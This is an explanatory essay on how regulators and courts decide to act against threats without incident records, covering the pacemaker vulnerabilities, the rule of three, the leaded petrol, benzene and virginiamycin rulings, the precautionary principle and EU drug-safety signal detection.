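# How institutions decide to act on threats that have no incident history yet

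## Why a record without incidents settles little, and what else can count as evidence

Regulators and security agencies sometimes have to decide whether to act against a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide what to do about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers with vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that an attacker could use. According to the American Hospital Association (2017), an attacker could get into a patient's device with commercially available equipment. The Washington Times (2017) quoted the FDA's warning that altered commands could drain the battery or pace the heart wrongly. Nobody had reported a patient harmed in this way.

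A clinic could install new software in about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode (Fortune, 2017), or a surgeon could replace the device. The FDA approved the software and advised against the surgery. The software also carried some risk. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, listed incomplete installation, lost settings and loss of function, all at rates well below 1 percent, though a failure rate of one in a thousand would still have affected 465 patients.

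The FDA had no incident to go on, meaning no event in which the threat had caused real harm outside a test. An institution in that position still needs an evidentiary threshold, which is the kind and amount of evidence it requires before taking a given action. When a harm has a long history, counts of past incidents can supply the evidence. Without those counts, the institution has to decide how much weight to give a clean record and what other evidence to accept.

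### Three situations that look alike

Sometimes no harm of the kind has ever occurred, from any source. A current example is mirror life, microbes built from molecules that are mirror images of those in natural organisms. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, estimates that they could be created in ten to thirty years. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, calls them strictly hypothetical but reports experts' warnings that they could threaten life as we know it. With no incidents to count, the dispute is about whether the feared mechanism would work.

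In other cases, the threat in question has caused no harm but similar ones have. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, while the first 167 patients given the new one have had none. The old agent's record is some evidence about the new one, but how much depends on how similar the two are. Similarity is especially hard to judge for software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that engineers had no convincing way to measure how similar two programs were, and could not say how much experience with an automatic landing system should count for a flight-control system.

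Sometimes the harm is real but its cause is disputed. The Covid-19 pandemic killed millions of people, but scientists disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), describes how this disagreement increased American worries about research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The cause is similarly in dispute when a medicine is suspected of having harmed a patient.

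Which evidence is useful depends on which of these situations an institution is in. If it waits for victims before acting on mirror life, the evidence will come too late to be useful. A plausible mechanism, though, is only weak evidence that a particular drug caused a particular death.

### When acting is worth its cost

Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss it would avert, and p the probability that the loss would otherwise occur. Acting costs C whatever happens, while not acting costs p × L on average. The basic decision rule is therefore to act when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

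A measure that costs 10 million dollars and would avert a loss of 10 billion is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 0.1 percent, since 10 million divided by 10 billion is 0.001. If the measure cost 1 billion, the threshold would be 10 percent. L is the loss averted, which may be less than the whole loss. If the 10-million-dollar measure prevented the disaster only half the time, the threshold would be 0.2 percent. C has to include any harm that the precaution itself does, such as the failed pacemaker updates.

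For a harm without precedent, L is also a guess. If the disaster might cost anywhere from 1 billion to 100 billion dollars, the break-even probability for the 10-million-dollar measure ranges from 1 percent down to 0.01 percent. The rule also uses averages and does not account for who pays, so a company that bears C while the public bears L has reason to resist a measure that is justified under the rule. Still, when the possible loss is very large compared with the cost of preventing it, even a small probability justifies action, and small probabilities are hard to rule out from a clean record.

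### How little a clean record excludes

Suppose each trial causes harm with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without harm is then (1 − p)^n. A high p would make a long run without harm very unlikely, so an assessor can rule out any p that gives such a run less than a 5 percent chance. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3 after taking logarithms. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" for n above 30 to surgeons who report operations without complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995).

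By this rule, 300 clean trials put an upper bound of 1 percent on the rate, which is ten times the probability at which the 10-million-dollar measure starts to pay for itself. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean trials. A hazard with a true rate of 0.1 percent would cause no incident in 300 trials about 74 percent of the time, so a clean record of that length is likely even if the hazard is real. If the decision concerns the chance of a disaster at one plant in one year, each trial is a plant-year, and an industry with 30 plants would need a century to collect 3,000 of them.

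However, the decision rule needs an estimate of the risk, and the bound is only an upper limit. For the new contrast agent, the rule of three gives 3/167, or 1.8 percent, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Winkler and colleagues instead began with a prior, a probability distribution for what an assessor believes before seeing the data. They centred it on the old agent's rate and gave a 95 percent chance that the new rate was below five times the old one. After 167 patients without a reaction, this prior yields a 0.022 percent probability that the next patient will have one, about eighty times lower than the bound. Most of that difference comes from the shape of the prior, since only a quarter of a reaction would be expected among 167 patients at the old rate. Priors meant to express ignorance did not help, because the 95 percent point ranged from just above zero to 1.8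 percent depending on which prior they chose.

Using the upper bound out of caution can even backfire. The newborn daughter of one of the three was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Taking the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate made it look about 2 percent likely that she had the disorder. With a rate drawn from what experts knew about the test, the figure was about 5 percent. The "cautious" input had made the illness look less likely. (Drug regulators meet a milder form of the problem. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, the rule can assign a side effect that no trial observed a higher frequency than it really has.)

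Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an observer with no prior belief, software that has run without failure for a time t0 has a t0/(t0 + t) chance of surviving a further time t. The chance of another failure-free period as long as the first is therefore 50:50. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To expect even odds of a billion more hours without failure, this observer would first have to see a billion, which would take over 100,000 years. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) revisits the argument and finds its basic message still valid. Cheap computing had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt had shifted to whether the simulation itself could be trusted.

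All of this assumes that the trials are independent and test the same thing, which is seldom true in practice. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) collect reasons why software failures cluster: a run of difficult inputs, a corrupted internal state after a first error, or an environment that grows steadily harsher. If 300 trials consist of 30 batches of ten near-copies, they count for about 30, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 percent to nearly 10. Salako and Zhao also show that in some scenarios a perfect record should give less confidence than one with a few failures. The reason is that a few isolated failures are some evidence against clustering.

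Conditions also change between the record and the decision. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much evidence an autonomous car's clean winter record provides about the same car in the same city in summer. Even with an assessor who is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count only as much as about 120 clean summer ones under deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

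An incident-free record is harder to interpret in security because attackers choose when to try. Perhaps nobody had attacked the pacemakers, so the 465,000 unharmed patients can't be counted as failed attacks. An attack might also have gone unnoticed, because a battery drained by an attacker could pass for a defective one. Applying the rule of three here, which would put the risk below one in 150,000 per device, ignores both problems.

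### What can stand in for incidents

Institutions that cannot count incidents use other evidence, which runs in rough order from the least direct to the most.

Theory is an argument from known mechanisms that something could happen. Thirty-eight scientists argued this way when they warned about mirror organisms while the field was in its infancy, as CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports. Theory can also support a claim of safety, as when engineers prove mathematically that a design cannot fail in a certain way. Littlewood and Strigini object that such a proof is about a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may leave out what matters. The same objection applies to theoretical claims of danger.

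A surrogate measure is something measurable now that stands in for a harm too rare or too late to observe. For instance, cracks in an engine's turbine blades can stand in for a blade breaking in flight. The physicist Richard Feynman examined the space shuttle's engines after the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, and his *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* shows how the choice of measure can change a safety record. American aviation regulators counted a crack as a failure. NASA officials came to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

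A laboratory demonstration goes further by producing the dangerous effect under controlled conditions. In computer security, a proof of concept does this by exploiting a flaw without attacking anyone. Another example is testing whether frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, can perform dangerous tasks. A demonstration shows that something is possible, but not how often it would happen outside the laboratory or whether anyone would want to do it.

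Near misses are events in ordinary use that stopped short of harm. Before Challenger, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the design has failed, even though the bridge still stands. He wrote that a safe first shot in Russian roulette is "little comfort for the next". Feynman and the officials drew opposite conclusions from the same flights, and the officials were wrong because they focused on the shuttle's survival and treated the erosion as a detail.

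Experts combine such partial evidence into a judgement, and intelligence analysts do the same with sources that outsiders usually cannot inspect. Both kinds of judgement are only as good as the people making them and their incentives. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If a precaution's break-even probability lay between those figures, the decision to take it depended on which expert was believed. Feynman pointed out that, on the managers' estimate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A safety officer who counted past rocket flights had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900. Financial motives can also bias judgement, which is a reason to check a claim but not to dismiss it. A year before the pacemaker repair, Muddy Waters, an investment firm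 that profits when share prices fall, published claims of security flaws in products from the pacemakers' original maker, St. Jude Medical, which sued for defamation.

The most direct substitute for a record of incidents is a suspected case, an actual injury that the threat may have caused. A cluster of suspected cases can amount to a signal, which is information that suggests a possible new danger and justifies investigating it, but doesn't prove it. When there are no suspected cases, the guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for them, how many people were followed, and for how long.

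Directness is not the same as strength. A few doubtful injury reports can weigh less than a well-understood mechanism.

### False alarms, misses and who has to prove what

An institution that acts on such evidence can err in two ways. A false alarm is action against a threat that turns out not to be real or not to matter. A miss is failure to act on a threat that turns out to be real, as with Challenger's seals. (A near miss is a kind of event, not a kind of error.) Lowering the threshold for action reduces misses but increases false alarms, and the decision rule can justify many false alarms for each miss avoided. Suppose there are 1,000 suspected threats, each with a 0.1 percent chance of being real and causing a loss of $10 billion. Spending $10 million on each costs $10 billion in total and averts, on average, one loss of $10 billion, so the policy breaks even with 999 false alarms. A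 high rate of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that an institution acts too readily, unless one also knows what the alarms cost. False alarms are also difficult to count, because the record shows no incident whether a precaution worked or was never needed.

False alarms do cause harm. In 2025 the US government halted 40 research projects under an order against dangerous work on pathogens. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and according to 虎嗅网 they were to stay halted under the White House's stricter 2026 policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules feared that the policy's vague wording would cause confusion. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter control, thought the policy could be too lax or too strict.

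The same policy puts the burden of proof on applicants for federal money, who must now assess the risks and benefits of their experiments before they apply. The side with the burden has to produce the evidence and loses if it cannot. When evidence is thin, who bears the burden often decides the outcome. After 300 clean trials of a product, for example, either side would lose if it had the burden, because the critics cannot show that the product is dangerous and the maker cannot show that its rate of harm is below 0.1 percent.

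The dilemma eases somewhat if an institution can undo a measure once better evidence arrives, because a false alarm then does only the damage that builds up before then, which lowers C. If the harm itself can't be undone, as with a self-replicating organism loose in the environment, an institution that waits for an incident loses the chance to learn from it. But measures that are reversible in principle may last, as the tuberculosis researchers discovered.

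For these reasons, a threshold for evidence only makes sense for a specific action. The FDA's evidence about the pacemakers was enough to justify a three-minute update but not surgery, because the probability of an attack was the same and surgery is much harder on the patient. Theory alone was enough for the White House to refuse federal money for mirror-life research in 2026, when no government had passed a law against the research.

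## How much proof courts demand before a regulator may act: leaded petrol, benzene and antibiotics in animal feed

When a regulator acts without a record of incidents, the companies that bear the cost can sue. Judges then have to decide how much evidence the law required, and their rulings set this out in unusual detail. Three such rulings, two American and one European, have shaped the law on unproven hazards. In each case, the feared illness was familiar, but nobody had proved that the product was causing it at the levels or in the way that worried the regulator.

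### Leaded petrol and the meaning of "endanger"

American refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923 to stop engines from knocking, and by the early 1970s cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the country's air. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut lead in steps over five years, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Makers of lead additives and refiners sued. A panel of three judges struck the rule down, but the full court restored it by five votes to four in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). (The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies.)

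Everyone agreed that lead is a poison, but they disputed how much of people's exposure came from exhaust, because people also took in lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old paint. According to an internal EPA memorandum, none of the studies cited on lead in dust directly linked exhaust to harm in anyone. The agency therefore used the amount of lead in the blood as a surrogate measure. Public health officials regarded 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood as unequivocal poisoning, and the EPA chose 40 as the level to prevent.

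The EPA had several kinds of evidence that lead from exhaust pushed people towards that level. Calculations suggested that breathing the air in parts of large cities and eating an average diet could bring an adult to 40 micrograms. Surveys found more lead in the blood of people who lived near busy roads, but could not measure what those people ate. Two laboratory studies did account for diet, and their subjects absorbed about as much lead from the air as the calculations predicted. The EPA also hypothesized that small children swallowed exhaust lead in street dust. But the dissenting judges counted at most three people with elevated levels among the 1,935 tested in a survey of seven cities.

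The majority rejected the companies' argument that "will endanger" required proof of actual, or at least probable, harm. It reasoned that a town in the path of a hurricane is in danger even if the storm then misses it. Elsewhere in the same Act, Congress had made regulation depend on an actual "adverse effect" on health, so it presumably meant something less by "endanger". The majority also rejected the argument that exhaust had to be dangerous by itself. Thirty micrograms of lead from the air might be harmless alone, but would bring a person who already had 30 from food to a dangerous 60.

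The judges reasoned that danger depends on both the chance of a harm and its severity, so a small chance of a grave harm can count as danger, as can a larger chance of a lesser one. They drew on a 1975 case about Reserve Mining, which discharged asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, a source of drinking water for nearby towns. Only an unproved medical theory linked swallowing the fibres to cancer. Another appeals court had still found a danger because cancer is so serious, but it gave the company a reasonable time to stop because the risk was remote.

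The D.C. Circuit concluded that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". The decision rule p > C/L gives the same relation between the probability p and the loss L when the cost C is fixed. The judges' formula leaves out cost, but the remedies in both cases made some allowance for it by giving the mining company time and letting the refiners reduce lead gradually.

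Certainty would have taken decades. Americans had breathed lead at the levels of the time for at most 20 years, so the effects of a lifetime's exposure could not have appeared yet. Researchers had no unexposed population for comparison and could not ethically expose people to lead as an experiment. The majority allowed the EPA to reason from trends, theory and incomplete data, though not from "hunches or wild guesses", and asked only whether the evidence as a whole gave the decision a rational basis. The ruling did not require the EPA to act, and the judges added that they might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead under the same test.

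Judge Wilkey, writing for three of the four dissenters, thought the argument over the legal test was semantic. He objected mainly to how the EPA had handled its evidence. The agency had discounted the seven-city survey for neglecting other sources of lead, while relying on studies with the same defect, without explaining why. He wrote that some of the explanations in the majority opinion were the judges' own rather than the EPA's. This criticism has force even though the EPA turned out to be right about exhaust. A federal health survey later found that average blood lead in the United States fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in leaded petrol.

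### Benzene and the requirement of a significant risk

Benzene is an industrial chemical that can cause leukaemia. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour day. The oil industry challenged the new limit, and the case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, reached the Supreme Court in 1980.

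The evidence that benzene causes leukaemia was strong for high exposures but weak for low ones. Turkish shoemakers who developed leukaemia had breathed between 150 and 650 ppm. A study of two Ohio factories found seven leukaemia deaths among 748 workers, when 1.4 were expected. The study first reported exposures of no more than about 15 ppm, but measurements at one factory had shown well over 100 ppm. Only a study by the Dow Chemical Company pointed to harm below 10 ppm, with three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 were expected. Those three had probably also worked with other suspect chemicals, and there were no leukaemia deaths among Dow's more heavily exposed workers.

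OSHA's policy was to assume that a carcinogen has no safe level unless someone proves otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. It did not argue that these studies proved a danger at 10 ppm. An industry witness estimated that the stricter limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected this estimate. It put the cost of the rule at $266 million for equipment, up to $205 million in the first year of operation, and about $34 million in each later year. If the witness was right, the recurring costs alone came to about $100 million for each death prevented.

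The Court struck the limit down by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the leading opinion, which is a plurality opinion because none had a majority on every point. The statute defined a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens reasoned that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that the existing limit left workers facing a "significant risk" before considering how low a new limit could go.

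OSHA had the burden of proving that long-term exposure to 10 ppm of benzene more likely than not posed a significant health risk. It had wanted industry to prove that a safe level existed. Industry could hardly have done so, because an absence of recorded harm cannot show that a risk is zero. The same policy could have justified costly limits on thousands of other suspect substances.

Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. If a drink of chlorinated water carries a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk is clearly not significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour that is 2 percent benzene carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The plurality left OSHA to draw the line between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million.

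The industry's own estimate of the risk may have been high enough to count as significant. Two deaths in six years among 30,000 workers is one death per 90,000 workers a year, or about one in 2,000 over a 45-year career. That is half the one-in-1,000 risk that the plurality said might be significant, and far above its example of a trivial risk. OSHA lost because it had never found that the risk was significant, and the plurality expressly left open what the evidence could have supported.

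The plurality also did not require scientific certainty. OSHA could act on the best available evidence, and could require air monitoring and medical tests even where exposure was below the limit it chose. It could then use the results to check whether its assumptions had been too optimistic and, if so, to justify a stricter limit later.

The justices did not settle whether a rule's benefits also had to justify its costs. In a separate opinion, Justice Powell thought that costs and benefits should bear a reasonable relation to each other, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*. A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an OSHA cotton dust standard that did not rest on such a comparison.

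*Ethyl* and the benzene ruling are more consistent than their outcomes suggest, because the EPA had found a "significant risk of harm" from leaded petrol, while OSHA had made no such finding for benzene. But the benzene ruling delayed protection for workers. In the mid-1980s, the D.C. Circuit described benzene's significant health risks as undisputed in *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC*. OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again in 1987, nine years after its first attempt, this time with the required finding. In the meantime, the law had allowed exposures that OSHA ultimately judged too dangerous.

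### Virginiamycin and the ban on "mere conjecture"

European farmers used to add low doses of antibiotics to feed because they made animals grow faster. This raised fears that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people, making related medicines ineffective. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, banned four of these antibiotics. Pfizer, the only maker of one of them, virginiamycin, challenged the ban in the EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court), which ruled in 2002.

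Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes how thin the evidence was. Denmark had banned virginiamycin first, after its veterinary laboratory warned that resistance could spread to people. The laboratory acknowledged that Danish doctors did not yet use the related medicines, so there was no acute threat. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition then concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It wanted measurements of how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark responded with an experiment on live rats, which it presented as new evidence of transfer, but the committee replied that the experiment added nothing new. The Council banned virginiamycin anyway, describing the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research.

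Pfizer accused the Council of pursuing "zero risk" for political reasons. The judges agreed that zero risk was not a permissible standard, according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals* (2002). A precaution could not rest on "mere conjecture" that nobody had scientifically verified. But the Council could act without conclusive proof that the risk was real or how serious its effects would be, because having to wait for people to fall ill would defeat the purpose of precaution.

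The judges required a scientific risk assessment that went beyond conjecture but did not have to prove harm. Independent experts had to carry it out openly before the ban, as thoroughly as the urgency allowed, using the best available data and the latest international research. It had to give the authorities enough information about the likelihood and severity of harm to judge whether the risk exceeded what society should accept. Because that judgement was political, the authorities could overrule the scientific committee, but only if they gave reasons of a scientific standard at least equal to the committee's.

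The judges found that the Council had met these conditions. Several studies supported a link between the feed additive and resistance in people, and resistance is almost irreversible once it has spread. It was therefore reasonable to protect medicines that doctors rarely used but might need later. The president of the court had already weighed the two sides in this way in 1999, when he refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending. The Court of Justice of the European Union reported at the time that he thought nobody could rule out the risk and that its consequences would be very serious.

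The judges applied their test leniently. They held that the committee's brief dismissal of the rat experiment was not a proper scientific opinion, and that the Council should normally have obtained one. But they excused the omission because the Council already knew enough to assess the experiment. In a parallel case brought by the manufacturer Alpharma, they upheld the ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, although the committee had given no opinion on it. They accepted research on other antibiotics and reports by international and national bodies as sufficient evidence.

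### The precautionary principle and its critics

The European virginiamycin ruling rests on the precautionary principle. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, describe it as a basis for political action against potentially severe or irreversible harm when uncertainty rules out a full analysis of risks or costs. The principle began in environmental policy, and the EU has extended it to public health and consumer safety. Under the ruling, an authority may act before harm is proved, provided that a scientific assessment shows a real risk. American law has no such general principle. The judges in *Ethyl* found a precautionary rule in the wording of one statute, and the benzene plurality found a rule that demands more proof in another.

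The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He considered a strong version, which calls for regulation whenever an activity might endanger health or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative. Both regulating and doing nothing can create such risks, so the principle, applied consistently, forbids every option. Sunstein argued that it seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

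Restricting lead or virginiamycin could have drawbacks of its own. Refiners argued that without lead they would need more crude oil to make petrol of the same quality. The antibiotics in feed also prevented some animal diseases, so a ban could leave farmers with more sick animals to treat, perhaps with other antibiotics.

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that it was meant to govern the burden of proof, not to choose between options. When a threat is serious, they argue, a lack of full proof is not by itself a reason to do nothing. An authority must still compare the risks of acting and not acting, and it can take provisional measures while it learns more. The Clean Air Act required a comparison of this sort before the EPA could prohibit a fuel additive outright. The agency had to find that the likely replacement would not be equally or more dangerous.

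This reply answers the charge that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis, but it makes the principle much weaker. Once an authority has estimated the risks on both sides, it can decide by comparing them, and the principle adds little. The principle matters most when nobody can make a good estimate. OSHA's policy on benzene is a warning for such cases, because industry could not have met the burden of proof. Provisional measures can also last. The EU never lifted its "interim" ban on virginiamycin, and from 2006 it prohibited all antibiotics used to promote growth.

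### American law after *Loper Bright*

Under the 1984 precedent *Chevron*, American judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still give weight to the agency's view. If Congress has left a decision to an agency's discretion, judges decide how far that discretion extends. They still defer to agencies on questions of fact and policy.

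The change makes obsolete the "great deference" that the *Ethyl* majority gave to the EPA's interpretation of "will endanger", but the judges also said they thought the interpretation was correct. In 1977 Congress wrote a similar idea into the Clean Air Act, which now covers pollution that in the EPA's judgement "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. The precautionary reading is therefore supported by the text and doesn't depend on deference. The benzene plurality interpreted its statute independently, as *Loper Bright* now requires. It also doubted that Congress would give an agency sweeping power over industry without saying so clearly. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has applied a similar presumption to rules of great economic and political significance.

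Agencies can still win under these rules. In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld soot limits that the Biden administration had introduced and the Trump administration wanted to revoke (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). The judges rejected the argument that the EPA had lacked the power to issue the limits.

In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and this "endangerment finding" became the basis for limits on vehicle emissions. The agency rescinded it in February 2026. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that repealing the standards for cars and power plants will cause about $780 billion in damage from air pollution, on top of the lost climate benefits.

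One of the EPA's justifications was that regulating vehicle emissions would be "futile". In terms of the decision rule, the EPA was claiming that regulation would avert very little of the loss, however large the danger. This again raises the question of how to treat one source among many, which the judges in *Ethyl* answered by adding the sources together. States, cities and environmental groups have sued. In a motion quoted in Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), they object that the EPA replaced its futility analysis between the proposal and the final rule, using methods and data it had not previously disclosed. Wilkey had made a similar complaint about lead, that much of the EPA's evidence arrived too soon before the final rule for the companies to challenge it.

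The first suit reached the D.C. Circuit on February 18, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026), a commentary that supports the repeal. By mid-August the court had still not set a schedule for the main arguments, a delay that *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026) criticised. After *Loper Bright*, the judges will decide for themselves whether the Clean Air Act allows the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases in this way. They will still owe the agency some deference on the scientific evidence. That deference now favours the repeal, as it favoured the restrictions on lead in 1976.

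## Drug safety: acting on suspected side effects before the cause is proven

Medicines regulators have a written procedure for weighing evidence before they act, whereas courts usually judge a regulator's evidence afterward. The procedure lets regulators take small steps on weak evidence and larger ones as evidence accumulates. They need it because a trial that finds no problems in a few thousand patients cannot rule out a rare side effect, and millions of people may later take the drug.

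### Reports without a denominator

Once a drug is on sale, doctors, pharmacists and patients can report any illness they suspect it caused. Manufacturers and national regulators pass the reports on to EudraVigilance, a database that the European Medicines Agency runs for the EU. According to the agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the database held 31.2 million reports on 17.9 million cases by the end of 2025, including about 1.8 million reports received that year.

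These reports do not give the rate of a side effect, because the database does not record how many people took each drug without trouble. The count of cases is also unreliable, because many reactions are never reported. Doctors may not recognise a reaction or may find reporting too much work, and *Adverse drug reactions reported by consumers for nervous system medications in Europe* (2013) warns that important serious and rare reactions may be under-reported as a result.

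The number of reports can also rise without any increase in risk. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) lists publicity about unfounded fears, rapid growth in sales and duplicate reports among the causes. A change in the law can have the same effect. In November 2017 the EU made it compulsory to pass on reports of non-serious reactions. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non-Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance* (Candore, Monzon and colleagues, 2021) found that these reports rose from under 25 percent to 62 percent of the European total.

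### From signal to recommendation

Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), a signal must point to a new, possibly causal link between a medicine and an event, or to a new aspect of a known link. The link must be "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action".

Reviewers first look for suspected side effects in the medical literature, warnings from other regulators and statistical summaries of the database. An unusual number of reports, or a few striking ones, is enough to justify a closer look.

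To validate a signal, reviewers read the individual reports. A case is stronger evidence if the illness began at a plausible time after the dose, faded when the patient stopped the drug and returned when the patient took it again. Reviewers also look for other explanations, a plausible mechanism and a link between dose and reaction, and they check whether the product's label already mentions the problem. If the evidence is strong enough, they can pass the signal on.

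A designated expert or member state then has 30 days to decide whether the agency's safety committee should examine the signal. A decision that it should, called confirmation, does not imply that the drug caused the illness. If the committee decides on a full assessment, it can require the manufacturer to supply more data from trials, reports and the literature. The standard timetable allows two months for the company to respond and two more for the assessment.

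The committee can then recommend anything from routine monitoring to a formal review of whether the drug should stay on the market. The intermediate options are changes to the label, letters to doctors and new studies. The guideline sets no numerical threshold for any of these. To decide how urgent a signal is, the committee considers how severe and reversible the reaction is, how many people take the drug, what would happen if they stopped and whether they have alternatives. These are the quantities in the decision rule, where C includes the loss of a useful treatment.

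The agency can take protective measures before an assessment is finished. Companies must report the most urgent problems within three working days. When the committee cannot establish a causal link, it calls the signal "refuted", but this reflects only the evidence available at the time, and new cases can reopen the question.

### How statistical screening works

Nobody can read 1.8 million reports a year closely, so regulators use statistics to choose which ones to examine. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) describes a simple method and applies it to the British database of suspected side effects. The database doesn't show how many people took each drug, so the method compares a drug's reports with the other reports in the database. If a drug does not cause liver failure, liver failure should make up about the same share of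 its reports as of the reports on other drugs.

Suppose a database contains the following reports:

| | Liver failure | Other events | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drug of interest | a = 12 | b = 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 600 | d = 199,400 | 200,000 |

Liver failure appears in a/(a + b) = 12/400, or 3 percent, of the reports on the drug. For all other drugs, the share is c/(c + d) = 600/200,000, or 0.3 percent. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the first share divided by the second, so here it is 10. If the drug's share had matched that of the other drugs, only 1.2 of its 400 reports would have mentioned liver failure.

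The classic rule raises an alert if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. If there were no real association, a value of 4 or more would occur about one time in 20. In this example it is about 87, with the usual correction for small numbers, so the drug easily meets all three conditions.

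The European Medicines Agency now uses a similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, which is (a/b)/(c/d). Here it is 10.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5.8 to 18. According to Candore and colleagues, an alert requires the lower end of the interval to be above 1, the event to be on a list of medically important events, and at least five cases, or three for medicines under additional monitoring, many of which are new. The agency calculates the ratio separately for five regions of the world, and an alert in one region is enough.

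Small counts can produce huge ratios of observed to expected reports. If the expected number of reports of a rare illness for some drug is 0.01, a single report gives a ratio of 100. Bayesian methods reduce this problem by assuming that the ratio is probably near 1 unless the evidence shows otherwise. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of a class of diabetes drugs, used a simple version that adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count. The single report then gives 1.5/0.51, or about 3. The ratio for the 12 reports of liver failure shrinks much less, from about 10 to about 7, because it is based on more reports.

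A high ratio does not measure risk. The drug in the example may not make liver failure ten times as likely, since doctors might prescribe it mainly to people whose livers are already failing. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, criticise a growing number of published studies for treating such ratios as proof of harm or using them to rank drugs by safety.

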